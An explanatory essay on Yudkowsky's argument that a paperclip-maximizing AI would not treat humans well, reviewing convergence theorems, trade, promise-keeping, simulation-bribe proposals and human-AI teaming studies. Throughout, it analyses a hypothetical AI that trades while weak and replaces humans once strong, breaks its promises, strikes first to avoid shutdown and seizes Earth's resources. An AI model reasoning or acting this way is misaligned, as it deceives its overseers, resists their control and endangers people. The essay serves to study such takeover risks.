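# "You can't get more paperclips that way": Yudkowsky's reply to the hope that a paperclip maximizer would treat humans well

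## What Yudkowsky's page argues

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI agent that always picks the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Writers on AI risk use it as the stock example of a very capable mind that wants something no human wants, and many of them call it Clippy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first described it in 2003. The goal is deliberately silly. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki article on a forum about rationality and AI, nobody is likely to build such a machine, and paperclips carry none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning a war.

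Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, wrote a short Arbital page, *You can't get more paperclips that way*, about a common reaction to Clippy. People look for reasons why Clippy would treat humans well, and suggest that it could get more paperclips by trading with us or learning from us. Yudkowsky answers that treating humans well would not get Clippy more paperclips.

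Yudkowsky was one of the most prolific contributors to Arbital, a website meant as a successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, and LessWrong's staff later moved its public pages to their own site, as they announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. The paperclip page is undated, but Yudkowsky probably wrote it between 2015 and 2017, since *What's up with Arbital?*, a post by Arbital's makers, addresses people who had followed the project since 2015.

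A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky makes Clippy's score proportional to the number of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe, and nothing else affects it. Clippy can value humans instrumentally, for what they help to bring about, but it cannot give them final value, which is value for their own sake.

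The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is true, Clippy is a possible mind, and getting smarter would not make it stop wanting paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as gaining resources. Steve Omohundro argued for a version of this in 2008 under the name "basic AI drives", and Bostrom gave both theses their current names in 2012.

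### From a kind plan to a better one

Yudkowsky starts with the tempting idea that if almost any goal would lead an AI to behave alarmingly, such as by grabbing resources or deceiving humans, perhaps it would also lead the AI to behave reassuringly. Someone then thinks of a policy (a whole plan of action), called π1, that is kind to humans and also produces paperclips.

Yudkowsky grants that π1 may well produce some. But Clippy ranks policies by how many paperclips they yield, and kindness earns no points in that ranking. Having found π1, it has no reason to stop, because it was never looking for an excuse to be nice. It keeps searching, and "generally", Yudkowsky writes, there will be an unkind policy π2 that yields more. So Clippy does not settle on π1. (In the page's two examples π1 is trading with humans and keeping them for their life experience. Both times π2 starts by taking them apart.)

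Part of this is simple mathematics. Write $\Pi$ for all the policies open to Clippy, $K$ for those that are kind to humans, and $C(\pi)$ for the paperclips Clippy expects from policy $\pi$. Since $K$ is a subset of $\Pi$,

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} C(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in K} C(\pi).$$

Limiting a search to kind policies removes options, so it cannot raise the best available score. The best score stays the same if some kind policy is among the best overall. It falls only if some unkind policy beats every kind one.

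The unkind policies are also a subset of $\Pi$, and the same inequality holds for them, so the mathematics doesn't rule out that the best paperclip plan is a kind one. The argument depends on whether the inequality above is strict, which is a factual question about what human labour, bodies and land are worth to a paperclip maker and what resources the alternatives would take. The orthogonality thesis doesn't answer this question either, because the possibility of an agent that wants only paperclips implies nothing about which plans make the most of them. "Generally" is a factual bet that someone has to check for each π1.

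The search also has to succeed. Yudkowsky counts agents with limited powers of thought as paperclip maximizers, so long as they prefer the option with more expected paperclips among those they have evaluated. A limited Clippy that never thinks of π2, or is too weak to carry it out, might well do π1. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, the parent article to the paperclip page, closes this gap by considering an instrumentally efficient agent: one that gets at least as much of what it wants as any strategy we can think of would get it. Then nobody has to predict Clippy's actual plan. A single feasible π2 that beats π1 is enough to rule π1 out. (It isn't enough to show that the final choice is unkind, since a cleverer kind policy might beat that π2. For that, every kind policy needs an unkind one above it.)

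### Why resources and not kindness

The case for expecting π2 to exist depends on the difference between broad and narrow strategies. Omohundro pointed out that all physical action takes space, time, matter and free energy. An agent will want to use every joule it can reach if, for any plan it has, there is a better-scoring plan that uses one more joule. This condition seems plausible for Clippy, and for an agent that wants diamonds or a galaxy full of happy people. "Gain resources" also describes a very broad class of strategies. The only alternative is to do without them, and it's hard to see how that would produce the most of anything.

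Kindness to humans is much more specific. It requires several billion particular bodies to stay fed, unharmed and in possession of a particular planet, and it is the best paperclip plan only if that arrangement of matter yields more paperclips than every other use of the same matter. A plan can be better than doing nothing and still be far from the best. LessWrong's article gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which gets you there when staying at home would not, but someone else is selling the trip for $400.

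Challenging the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky argued that a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms it can use, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost (quoted in Caplan 2016). Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". This is roughly what the orthogonality thesis requires and, as noted above, it leaves the factual question open.

### A model of an indifferent agent

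In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the intuition about resources into theorems. Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. More resources make more actions possible, and actions can consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of a score for each region's final state, and it picks the strategy with the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there, and the region where humans live can be modeled this way.

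Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it returns more resources than it uses, as solar panels do when they produce more energy than it took to make them. Let $u$ be the best total the agent can reach in all the other regions without taking anything from the human one. If a cheap lunch in the human region would supply the resources for a strategy elsewhere worth more than $u$, then every optimal strategy includes at least one resource-producing action in the human region. This is because the human region contributes the same constant $c$ whatever happens there, so leaving it alone yields at most $u + c$, while using the cheap lunch yields more.

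A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about humans. If the state of the human region can change the agent's utility by at most $\Delta$, the result still holds whenever the lunch makes possible something elsewhere worth more than $u + \Delta$. Mild fondness therefore doesn't protect humans when the agent can gain enough elsewhere.

These results are weaker than they may sound, because a resource-producing action can be as mild as installing one solar panel in a desert or buying steel from the inhabitants. The theorems rule out an agent that ignores the region altogether, but they don't show that the agent would choose π2.

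The destructive outcome comes from a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of $m$ bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and leaves that bit permanently disordered, or it can use one unit to flip a bit. It wants 1s, and how much each 1 counts depends on its region. If 1s in the human region count for nothing and the other regions start with at least $m$ zeros in total, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the human region, or all but one. Suppose two were left unburned. If a 0 remained in another region, the agent could burn one of the two and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained in the other regions, the agent must have burned a bit there that it could have kept by burning one of the two instead.

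If the agent gives the human region a positive weight, it burns bits there or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. Clippy is arguably closer to this second case, since a paperclip on Earth counts as much as a paperclip anywhere else. In both cases, the inhabitants' own preferences about their region go unmet.

But the bits in the example can't offer services, so the example assumes that the human region is worth most as fuel or as raw material for the agent's goal, which a defender of π1 denies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent cooperates for as long as cooperation brings in more than force would. They think it is reasonable to assume that cooperation brings in more only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They add that a square metre of land gets on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the biomass on it holds another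 10⁸ joules on average. Space holds far more energy, but the agent can take both, so to conclude that it would spare the Earth, one would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. That looks hard to show for an agent as powerful as they have in mind. They admit that the model is otherwise very simple, with an agent that stands outside the world it acts on and maximizes perfectly.

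### What the philosophers dispute

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that something useful to have isn't always rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow's ends, but Gallow won't try to become one because the time and the risk of failure outweigh the benefit. To see which pursuits remain rational once such drawbacks are counted, Gallow draws an agent's desires at random from all possible desires and asks which choices become more likely. In a one-off choice between two options, neither becomes more likely. With more options and sequences of choices, some biases appear towards acts that leave less to chance, keeping one's current desires, and acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards gaining resources or staying alive. The bias towards having more choices later can even lead an agent to risk death. If offered either a safe option that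 ends the game or a round of Russian roulette after which survivors get the same offer again, such an agent tends to pick the roulette.

Gallow's agents have random desires, which may concern how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. One of them might dislike interrupting its calculation of the digits of π to conquer anybody. Clippy has no such preferences by definition, and we know its desires, so we don't need to draw them at random. Gallow's result therefore counts against the claim that most goals favour seizing resources, but does little to weaken the claim that maximizing paperclips favours it. The point about losses does apply to Clippy, because π2 has to yield more paperclips even after subtracting those Clippy would expect to lose if the attempt failed.

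Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. This is the subset point again, since adding options never makes the best available option worse.

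Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, though, and Tarsney proves that for such choices no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that wants only to avoid one particular outcome prefers the first position, and an agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second.

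Tarsney, then, disputes how many situations the convergence claim covers. The similar complaint about Benson-Tilsen and Soares is that they assume too much about the environment. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would tempt almost any maximizer. Most Clippy stories are about such an agent. Even for such an agent, gaining power is different from taking it from others, and Tarsney leaves open when gaining it requires taking it.

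Both criticisms mostly concern whether Clippy is typical. Yudkowsky's argument is about an agent with no final concern for humans, and by itself it gives no reason to think that real AI systems will be like that. According to LessWrong's article, convergence claims describe the space of possible agents and do not predict what any laboratory will build. If you care about a particular oak tree, you won't cut it down for wood, even if doing so would serve most other goals.

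In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to treating real AI systems as Clippies, since Clippy has no second value to hold it back. Money serves many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI system with several values might hold back in the same way, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show it would want power badly enough to disempower humanity to get it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats convergence as a conditional thesis and studies it experimentally, using a judge model to score real language models' answers for signs of it.

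### Agents that stop at enough

One can also object that an agent might want some paperclips and then stop. Herbert Simon proposed such agents in 1956. They "satisfice", meaning they carry out any plan that clears a set threshold. Clippy's utility keeps rising with every extra paperclip, so it is not a satisficer. The objection is therefore about whether we should expect maximizers at all.

Yudkowsky discussed AIs that would settle for a good-enough result in 2024, in posts that MIRI republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. His simpler reply is that if a company built an AI that ran off into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. His technical reply is that building a maximizer is also a way to get a good-enough result. A very lazy person who could have tireless genies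 might find that getting some was the laziest option, and a lazy AI might likewise build a successor that isn't lazy, or rewrite itself into one. Yudkowsky adds that training may well produce an AI with a jumble of goals, and if even one of them can always be met a little better with more energy, the AI will want all the sunlight.

The genie argument shows that a satisficer may build a maximizer, but not that it will, because a rule that accepts any good enough plan doesn't determine which one the agent carries out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raised the same worry in 2016 and still thought that designs with limited ambitions were a promising line of research. LessWrong's article also allows for an exception. An agent would probably take only the resources it needed if it counted its own impact as a cost and could satisfy its goals with bounded effort in a bounded region of space and time. Someone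 would have to build it that way on purpose, and if they got it wrong, it would default to taking more than it needed.

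## Would a paperclip maximizer trade with humans?

Trade is the first way of treating humans well that Yudkowsky considers on the Arbital page. It is supported by a theorem from the economist David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. The gain depends on comparative advantage, which means being able to make a good while giving up less of other goods than the partner would. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of a master weaver who winds yarn better than the apprentice but leaves the winding to the apprentice, because every hour the master spends winding is an hour away from the loom.

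The hopeful argument is quite strong with Clippy in the master's place. Humans may be worse than Clippy at every task, but if they are less bad at some than at others, and Clippy's time is scarce, Clippy will do better to hand some tasks over. Becoming more capable doesn't obviously change this, since the better Clippy gets at its best task, the more it gives up by spending an hour on anything else. Clippy doesn't have to like humans for any of this to hold.

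### Freedonia and Sylvania

In the 2024 essay that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky explains the theorem with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both goods faster. But it takes 36 minutes to make a hotdog, enough time to make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania takes an hour, enough time to make only 1.5 buns. Sylvania therefore has the comparative advantage in hotdogs, and both countries gain from trading at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog. In Yudkowsky's example, they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Freedonia spends 8 hours baking the buns instead of 9 hours making the hotdogs itself, and Sylvania spends 15 hours making the hotdogs instead of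 20 hours baking the buns.

### What the theorem leaves out

Both countries save time compared with not trading. The theorem doesn't cover the case where Freedonia invades Sylvania, clears the land and settles it with faster workers.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, points out that the argument for trade relies on an unstated assumption, that each side owns itself and can choose to be left alone. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine. If an English dictator conquered Portugal, it would still be efficient for each country to specialize, and the dictator would presumably make them do so. But whether the Portuguese gained anything would depend on what the dictator wanted. If they refused to take part, they would die, whereas in Ricardo's model they could make their own cloth and wine.

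Yudkowsky's historical example is the European arrival in America. The labour of Native Americans wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on, so Ricardo's law gave Europeans no selfish reason to leave them that land. The reply corrects the wording slightly. The law does imply that Europe could get richer by trading peacefully, but it doesn't rule out getting even richer by taking the land. Another objection is that colonists did trade extensively with Native Americans. They bought furs, deerskins and large tracts of land, and for a time wampum shell beads were legal currency in Massachusetts. This is good evidence that a large gap in power doesn't rule out trade. It is less reassuring for Clippy's human partners, because the trade did not stop colonists from taking land as well.

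The theorem also takes no account of what it costs to keep a trading partner alive. As Yudkowsky points out, the arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour just goes on existing. Horses need hay, and after cars arrived it wasn't always worth paying for the hay, so some horses went to the glue factory. (The reply objects that horses never traded with their owners in the first place, since they couldn't opt out. Either way, the theorem didn't protect them.)

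Horses came up again in 2025, in arguments about whether people would still have jobs once AI could do everything. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argued that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialize, trade with them and become more productive. So many readers asked about horses that he wrote a follow-up, *What About The Horses?* (2025). One reader objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough pay to eat. Tabarrok had allowed for this, calling the hopeful case plausible and supported by history but not a mathematical deduction. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, which argues the other side, also says that no law of economics keeps the number of jobs or the level of pay above any threshold. It notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

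These writers mostly have in mind an economy in which humans own the AIs and spend some of the gains on things other humans make. Clippy would be a much worse customer, because it has no taste for live music or handmade furniture and would pay for human work only if that led to more paperclips.

Clippy also isn't short of labour in the way the master weaver is. There is only one master, but Clippy can build another machine whenever that takes fewer resources than employing a human. Matter and energy are still scarce, and humans use up both. So the important comparison is between what humans and machines would produce with the same resources.

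### When replacement beats trade

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans would make 10 paperclips a day for Clippy and machines using the same energy would make 1,000. Removing the humans and installing the machines would make Clippy lose 5,000 paperclips, once. The machines would make 990 more paperclips a day than the humans, so Clippy would recover that loss on the sixth day. If the humans would fight back, and Clippy expects to lose another 200,000 paperclips in the conflict, it would have 205,000 to make up, and trading would leave it with more paperclips until about day 207.

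In general, replacement wins when

$$T\,(m - h) > R + L,$$

where $T$ is the number of days, $m$ and $h$ are the daily output of machines and humans, $R$ is the cost of removing the humans, and $L$ is the expected loss from conflict. Human output here means what is left after Clippy has paid for explaining the work and checking it.

If $R$ and $L$ are fixed, the left side eventually overtakes them whenever machines produce more than humans. Clippy counts paperclips over the whole lifetime of the universe, so it would accept a wait of 207 days or 207 million years. An argument that trade would last has to show either that humans would match the machines' output or that the loss from conflict also grows with time. The first looks hopeless against a very advanced Clippy. Yudkowsky remarks that it would be odd if humans could turn the same sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wants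 than the superintelligence could.

The second is more promising. If humans might win the war and switch Clippy off, it would risk losing all its future paperclips. Suppose it also makes a million paperclips a day elsewhere (another invented number), and a war has a one in a thousand chance of ending all its production. That risk reduces its expected output by about 1,001 paperclips for every future day, more than the 990 it would gain from replacement. On those numbers it should keep trading, however patient it is.

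But Clippy can trade while humans are dangerous, use the proceeds to grow stronger, and replace humans once the risk is low enough. Each day it waits, it forgoes only 990 paperclips. If Clippy expects to become strong enough eventually, it should expect more paperclips from this policy than from trading forever. Humans might be unable to tell the two policies apart until Clippy replaces them.

Yudkowsky and Soares give historical precedents in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. The British East India Company offered to make Mir Jafar, a military commander, the ruler of Bengal, but the Company was soon ruling it instead. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some Europeans mostly kept their deals, and that some rulers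 rewarded foreign supporters generously. But a sense of honour, which Clippy lacks, may explain those cases.

### Ants, wars and contracts

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that this is mainly because we can't talk to them. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, so Grace guesses that one could hire a colony for about $5 a day in sugar. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass at roughly 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs Grace expects on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners, by comparison, charge about $35 an hour. Ants could also clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings much better than people can. But ants may lack the memory to keep a bargain, and we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it, whereas an AI could tell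 us these things.

This is a good argument against the slogan. In terms of the condition above, communication raises $h$, because human labour is worth more when Clippy can direct it. It could also reduce $R$ and $L$. Grace notes that even an unskilled creature can be useful by getting out of the way, which saves the effort of killing it. But communication doesn't lower $m$. Grace concedes that ants can do many things we can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything we can. And humans can only get out of the way if there is somewhere to go that Clippy doesn't want.

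*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026), focuses on what both sides lose in a war. An AI is legally the property of the company that made it. A company that discovers its AI has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or reprogram it, so the AI has a reason to strike first. In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. If they ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

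A peace treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that AIs and humans can make small bargains, such as trading computing power for a new vaccine. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 of them each side has 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two today, and that in a randomized trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace.

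The model depends heavily on 5,000 being all that an attacker ever gets. If a victorious AI can put what it captured to work, its total keeps growing too, and trade catches up only if it yields more per round than conquest does, which is again the comparison of $m$ with $h$. The model also leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean that cooperation needs more rounds to win, but that's only true if the discounting is mild. If each round has more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected total from trade is below 3/0.0006 = 5,000, and attacking yields more. Clippy isn't impatient, but it would have to allow for the possibility that humans end the trade by attacking it.

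Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of roughly human ability, with wide margins on either side. They allow that a much stronger system might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. They also say that human labour has to stay valuable, since trading resources would keep the peace only until the resources had changed hands. They think comparative advantage could keep labour valuable long after AIs surpass humans at everything, but this again raises the problems of upkeep and replacement. In a footnote they suggest a "dead hand" system that would destroy things AIs value if AIs took over. That would raise $L$ directly, provided that Clippy couldn't disable it first. Their proposal might well keep the peace with a weak Clippy, but it offers much less protection against one that is strong or expects to become strong.

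### Promises

If Clippy would trade with humans while weak and turn on them later, they could try to get a promise in advance. While they can still shut the young AI down, they would agree to let it grow into a superintelligence, and it would agree to spend part of the universe's resources on a future that humans would like.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would break its promise. It wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake, and nobody could punish it once it was a superintelligence. Even if the AI could bind itself, humans couldn't tell whether it had. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car from a seller who knows whether the car works and whether you can tell. If you can't, the seller has no reason to offer a good car. Similarly, the AI gains by keeping its word only if humans would otherwise have refused to release it.

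One can write this as an inequality. Suppose the AI promises a share $s$ of what it will control. Let $a$ be the chance that humans release an AI that would keep the promise, and $b$ the chance that they release one that would break it. Being the kind of AI that keeps its promise pays only if

$$a\,(1 - s) > b.$$

If humans can't tell an honest AI from a dishonest one, $a$ equals $b$, and keeping the promise loses paperclips however small the humans' share is. For humans to get half the universe, they would have to be more than twice as likely to release the honest AI. A very small share would require only a slight ability to tell the two apart, but that ability would have to be real, because the grown AI could work out whether the humans' choice had depended at all on its honesty.

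Clippy could still have good reason to keep its word to another superintelligence. Researchers at MIRI designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and even if they are written in different programming languages. So an agent can get more of what it wants by cooperating when each side can read the other's mind. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans can't read an AI nearly well enough for this, because they would have to predict how it will decide after it has become far smarter.

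### Paying Clippy from another world

Soares had also argued that clever simulation arguments wouldn't force a superintelligence to spare us. In reply, Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that people who had built a safe superintelligence could reward an AI for sparing us. These people might live in another branch of the quantum multiverse or belong to a civilization similar to ours. They would run many convincing simulations of worlds about to build advanced AI and watch what each AI did after taking over. If an AI altered itself so that it would never harm the humans on Earth, and did so before it was smart enough to see through the simulation, they would give it ten real planets. Otherwise, it would get at most a server to run on.

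An AI that has just taken over the real world can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Sparing the Earth means losing one planet if its world is real and gaining ten if it's simulated. If $p$ is the probability that it's in such a simulation, the expected gain is larger than the expected loss when $10p > 1 - p$, or when $p$ is above 1/11 (about 9%). Under this proposal, Clippy still does whatever yields the most paperclips, and the simulations are meant to make sparing us the way to get them.

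Clippy might have to give up more than one planet, because keeping the Earth habitable could slow its expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach forever. That is only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, and Matolcsi thinks the successful humans could give Clippy more than that in return. Matolcsi also admits that an AI might not take the simulation idea seriously, or might kill a great many people in its hurry to take over before anyone stopped it.

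Commenters doubted that the offer was credible. One pointed out that nobody today can bind people who will live long after the danger has passed, and who may prefer to keep their planets. Another replied that an AI would still want the deal if it saw a 50% chance of humans keeping their promise. Matolcsi agreed that no such promise could be binding, but thought people would usually honour one that required so little of what they had, as a rich adult might keep a childhood vow to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on action figures. Someone else argued that a victorious AI could run its own simulations, in which sparing humans earned nothing, and could put more resources into this than humans could because it wins in more worlds. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes relatively few resources. The AI would also have to offer more than humans who would happily give several planets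 to save one Earth.

In the same discussion, Soares objected that the number of simulations wouldn't influence an AI that cares about the universe beyond its own senses. The payment could, but the survivors may be too poor to pay. If 75 even-odds quantum coincidences separate our world from one that succeeds, everything the survivors own wouldn't buy the losers a single star. Matolcsi replied that the payers could come from branches that split off long ago, where success may be much more common. Soares answered that those people would have far more doomed civilizations to rescue, and no special reason to choose ours.

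The two then argued privately while working out the terms of a bet. Soares conceded that he was wrong to object that simulators couldn't match their simulations closely enough to real AIs, and that the share of payers acting on such a bargain might not be vanishingly small. But he still thought that the scheme amounted to an AI selling its makers to aliens, and that what happened to humans would depend heavily on the buyers' whims, so humans should expect a strange future more than a pleasant one.

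## Would it keep humans for their experience, their art or their own sake?

Humans might have something to offer Clippy besides labour. Yudkowsky's second example of π1 on the Arbital page is a plan to keep humans because their varied lives keep giving them new experiences, which might now and then lead someone to suggest a better way to make paperclips. His π2 is to take every human brain apart, archive its contents, and simulate a far wider range of agents and situations than humans could offer. Clippy would choose the simulations from which it would learn the most about making paperclips.

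The archive replaces what people already know, and the simulations replace what they would have learned later. The archive works only if Clippy can read a brain without losing anything it might need later. Until it can, Clippy has some reason to wait, because it can't restore a brain it has destroyed. It would lose that reason sooner if it became confident that nothing in our heads was worth the wait.

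Clippy would prefer the simulations to living people only if they used fewer resources. A human runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky notes in the essay that MIRI republished, and a detailed simulation of a brain on today's computers would use far more. But Clippy wouldn't have to simulate brains in detail, or simulate anything human. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence that needed diverse advice could design AI minds that differ from each other far more than humans do and use much less energy.

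### Do humans improve a strong AI's answers?

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans have already stopped being useful to AI in some narrow fields. They write that a human-AI chess team plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured humans alone, an AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, teams beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever member was better alone by 0.23.

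When humans were better than the AI at a task, the team outperformed the humans by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers got both results with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

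Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers studied generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, teams of humans and AI beat humans alone by 0.53. Only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone, and in those the teams fell short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the pattern matches the earlier one, and the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

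The medical results are more mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. According to the medical news service epocrates, Brodeur and colleagues reported in *Science* in April 2026 that a model had found the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians.

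Better teamwork can help the doctors. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had clinicians and an AI diagnose each case separately, and the AI then wrote up where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians in the trial reached 85% accuracy when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% using traditional resources. But this comparison measures how much the AI helps clinicians, and Clippy would care about how much clinicians help the AI. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that clinicians with AI did not always beat the AI alone in the studies that tested both. They call the evidence preliminary.

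These results mostly fit what Yudkowsky and Soares say, but they are not a very good test of π1. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a human made the final decision, so a team could do worse than the AI alone even when the human knew something the AI didn't. Clippy would make the final decision itself, treating our suggestions as evidence and ignoring the ones that were probably wrong. An agent that weighs evidence well shouldn't expect more evidence to make it do worse.

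In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) came closer to the right test by letting a formula make the final decision. They took 2,133 written cases with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, gave the same cases to five language models, and combined the lists, giving more weight to sources that had been more accurate. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians. Adding physicians still made the combined answer more accurate, because humans and models made different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it 30% to 38% of the time.

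This is good evidence that a worse adviser can still be useful to a better one. But the models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now very old and left out the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, so the physicians had many mistakes to fix.

A much more capable AI would leave them fewer. If it gets a fraction $e$ of its answers wrong, no adviser can raise its accuracy by more than $e$. At an error rate of 40%, that is a possible gain of 40 percentage points. At one in a million, it is a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Even this gain requires the adviser to be right where the AI is wrong. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that if two agents' mistakes coincide too often, no way of combining their answers and confidence levels beats the better agent. (Their formula for the largest possible gain can't be exactly right, since it implies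 that a partner who guesses at random could fix half the errors. The ceiling of $e$ doesn't depend on it.)

A defender of π1 can still reply that even a rare mistake could lose a great many paperclips. If Clippy's plan for a whole galaxy had a flaw that some human would have noticed, that person's advice could be worth more paperclips than the Earth is. Guo and colleagues also leave out discussions that produce an answer neither side had before, and a good suggestion from someone's life experience might be such an answer. So the evidence suggests that human advice becomes less valuable as the AI improves, but it doesn't show that the advice would be worthless to a superintelligence.

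Clippy also has to compare our advice with other advice it could get for the same resources. Zöller and colleagues found that groups of humans and language models beat groups of language models alone, which supports keeping some humans around. But nobody had designed those five models to make different mistakes. Clippy could design its advisers that way, and it would have the archive too.

### Art, truth and symmetry

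Many people hope that an AI with a nicer goal than paperclips would need us. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought an AI that liked to make things as simple as possible would come to love humans because we are so good at simplifying. They say a similar argument about art is remarkably common, that the AI will have aesthetic preferences and so will keep humans around to make art.

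They also include Elon Musk's plan for his company xAI, which was, as they described it in 2025, to build an AI that cares as much as possible about truth and curiosity. It would keep humans, on this plan, because we produce truths and are interesting.

"Truth" and "art" sound so good that people can easily assume good things will follow from valuing them, so Yudkowsky and Soares use symmetry instead. They ask whether an AI that loved symmetry would keep humans, who are bilaterally symmetrical and make a lot of car wheels, which are even more symmetrical.

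An AI that valued symmetry would keep humans only if it found that they were the best source of it. They almost certainly aren't, because the AI could rearrange our atoms into something more symmetrical, or turn our cities into factories for symmetrical objects. An AI that just wants to know as many truths as possible wouldn't need humans either, because it can do arithmetic forever.

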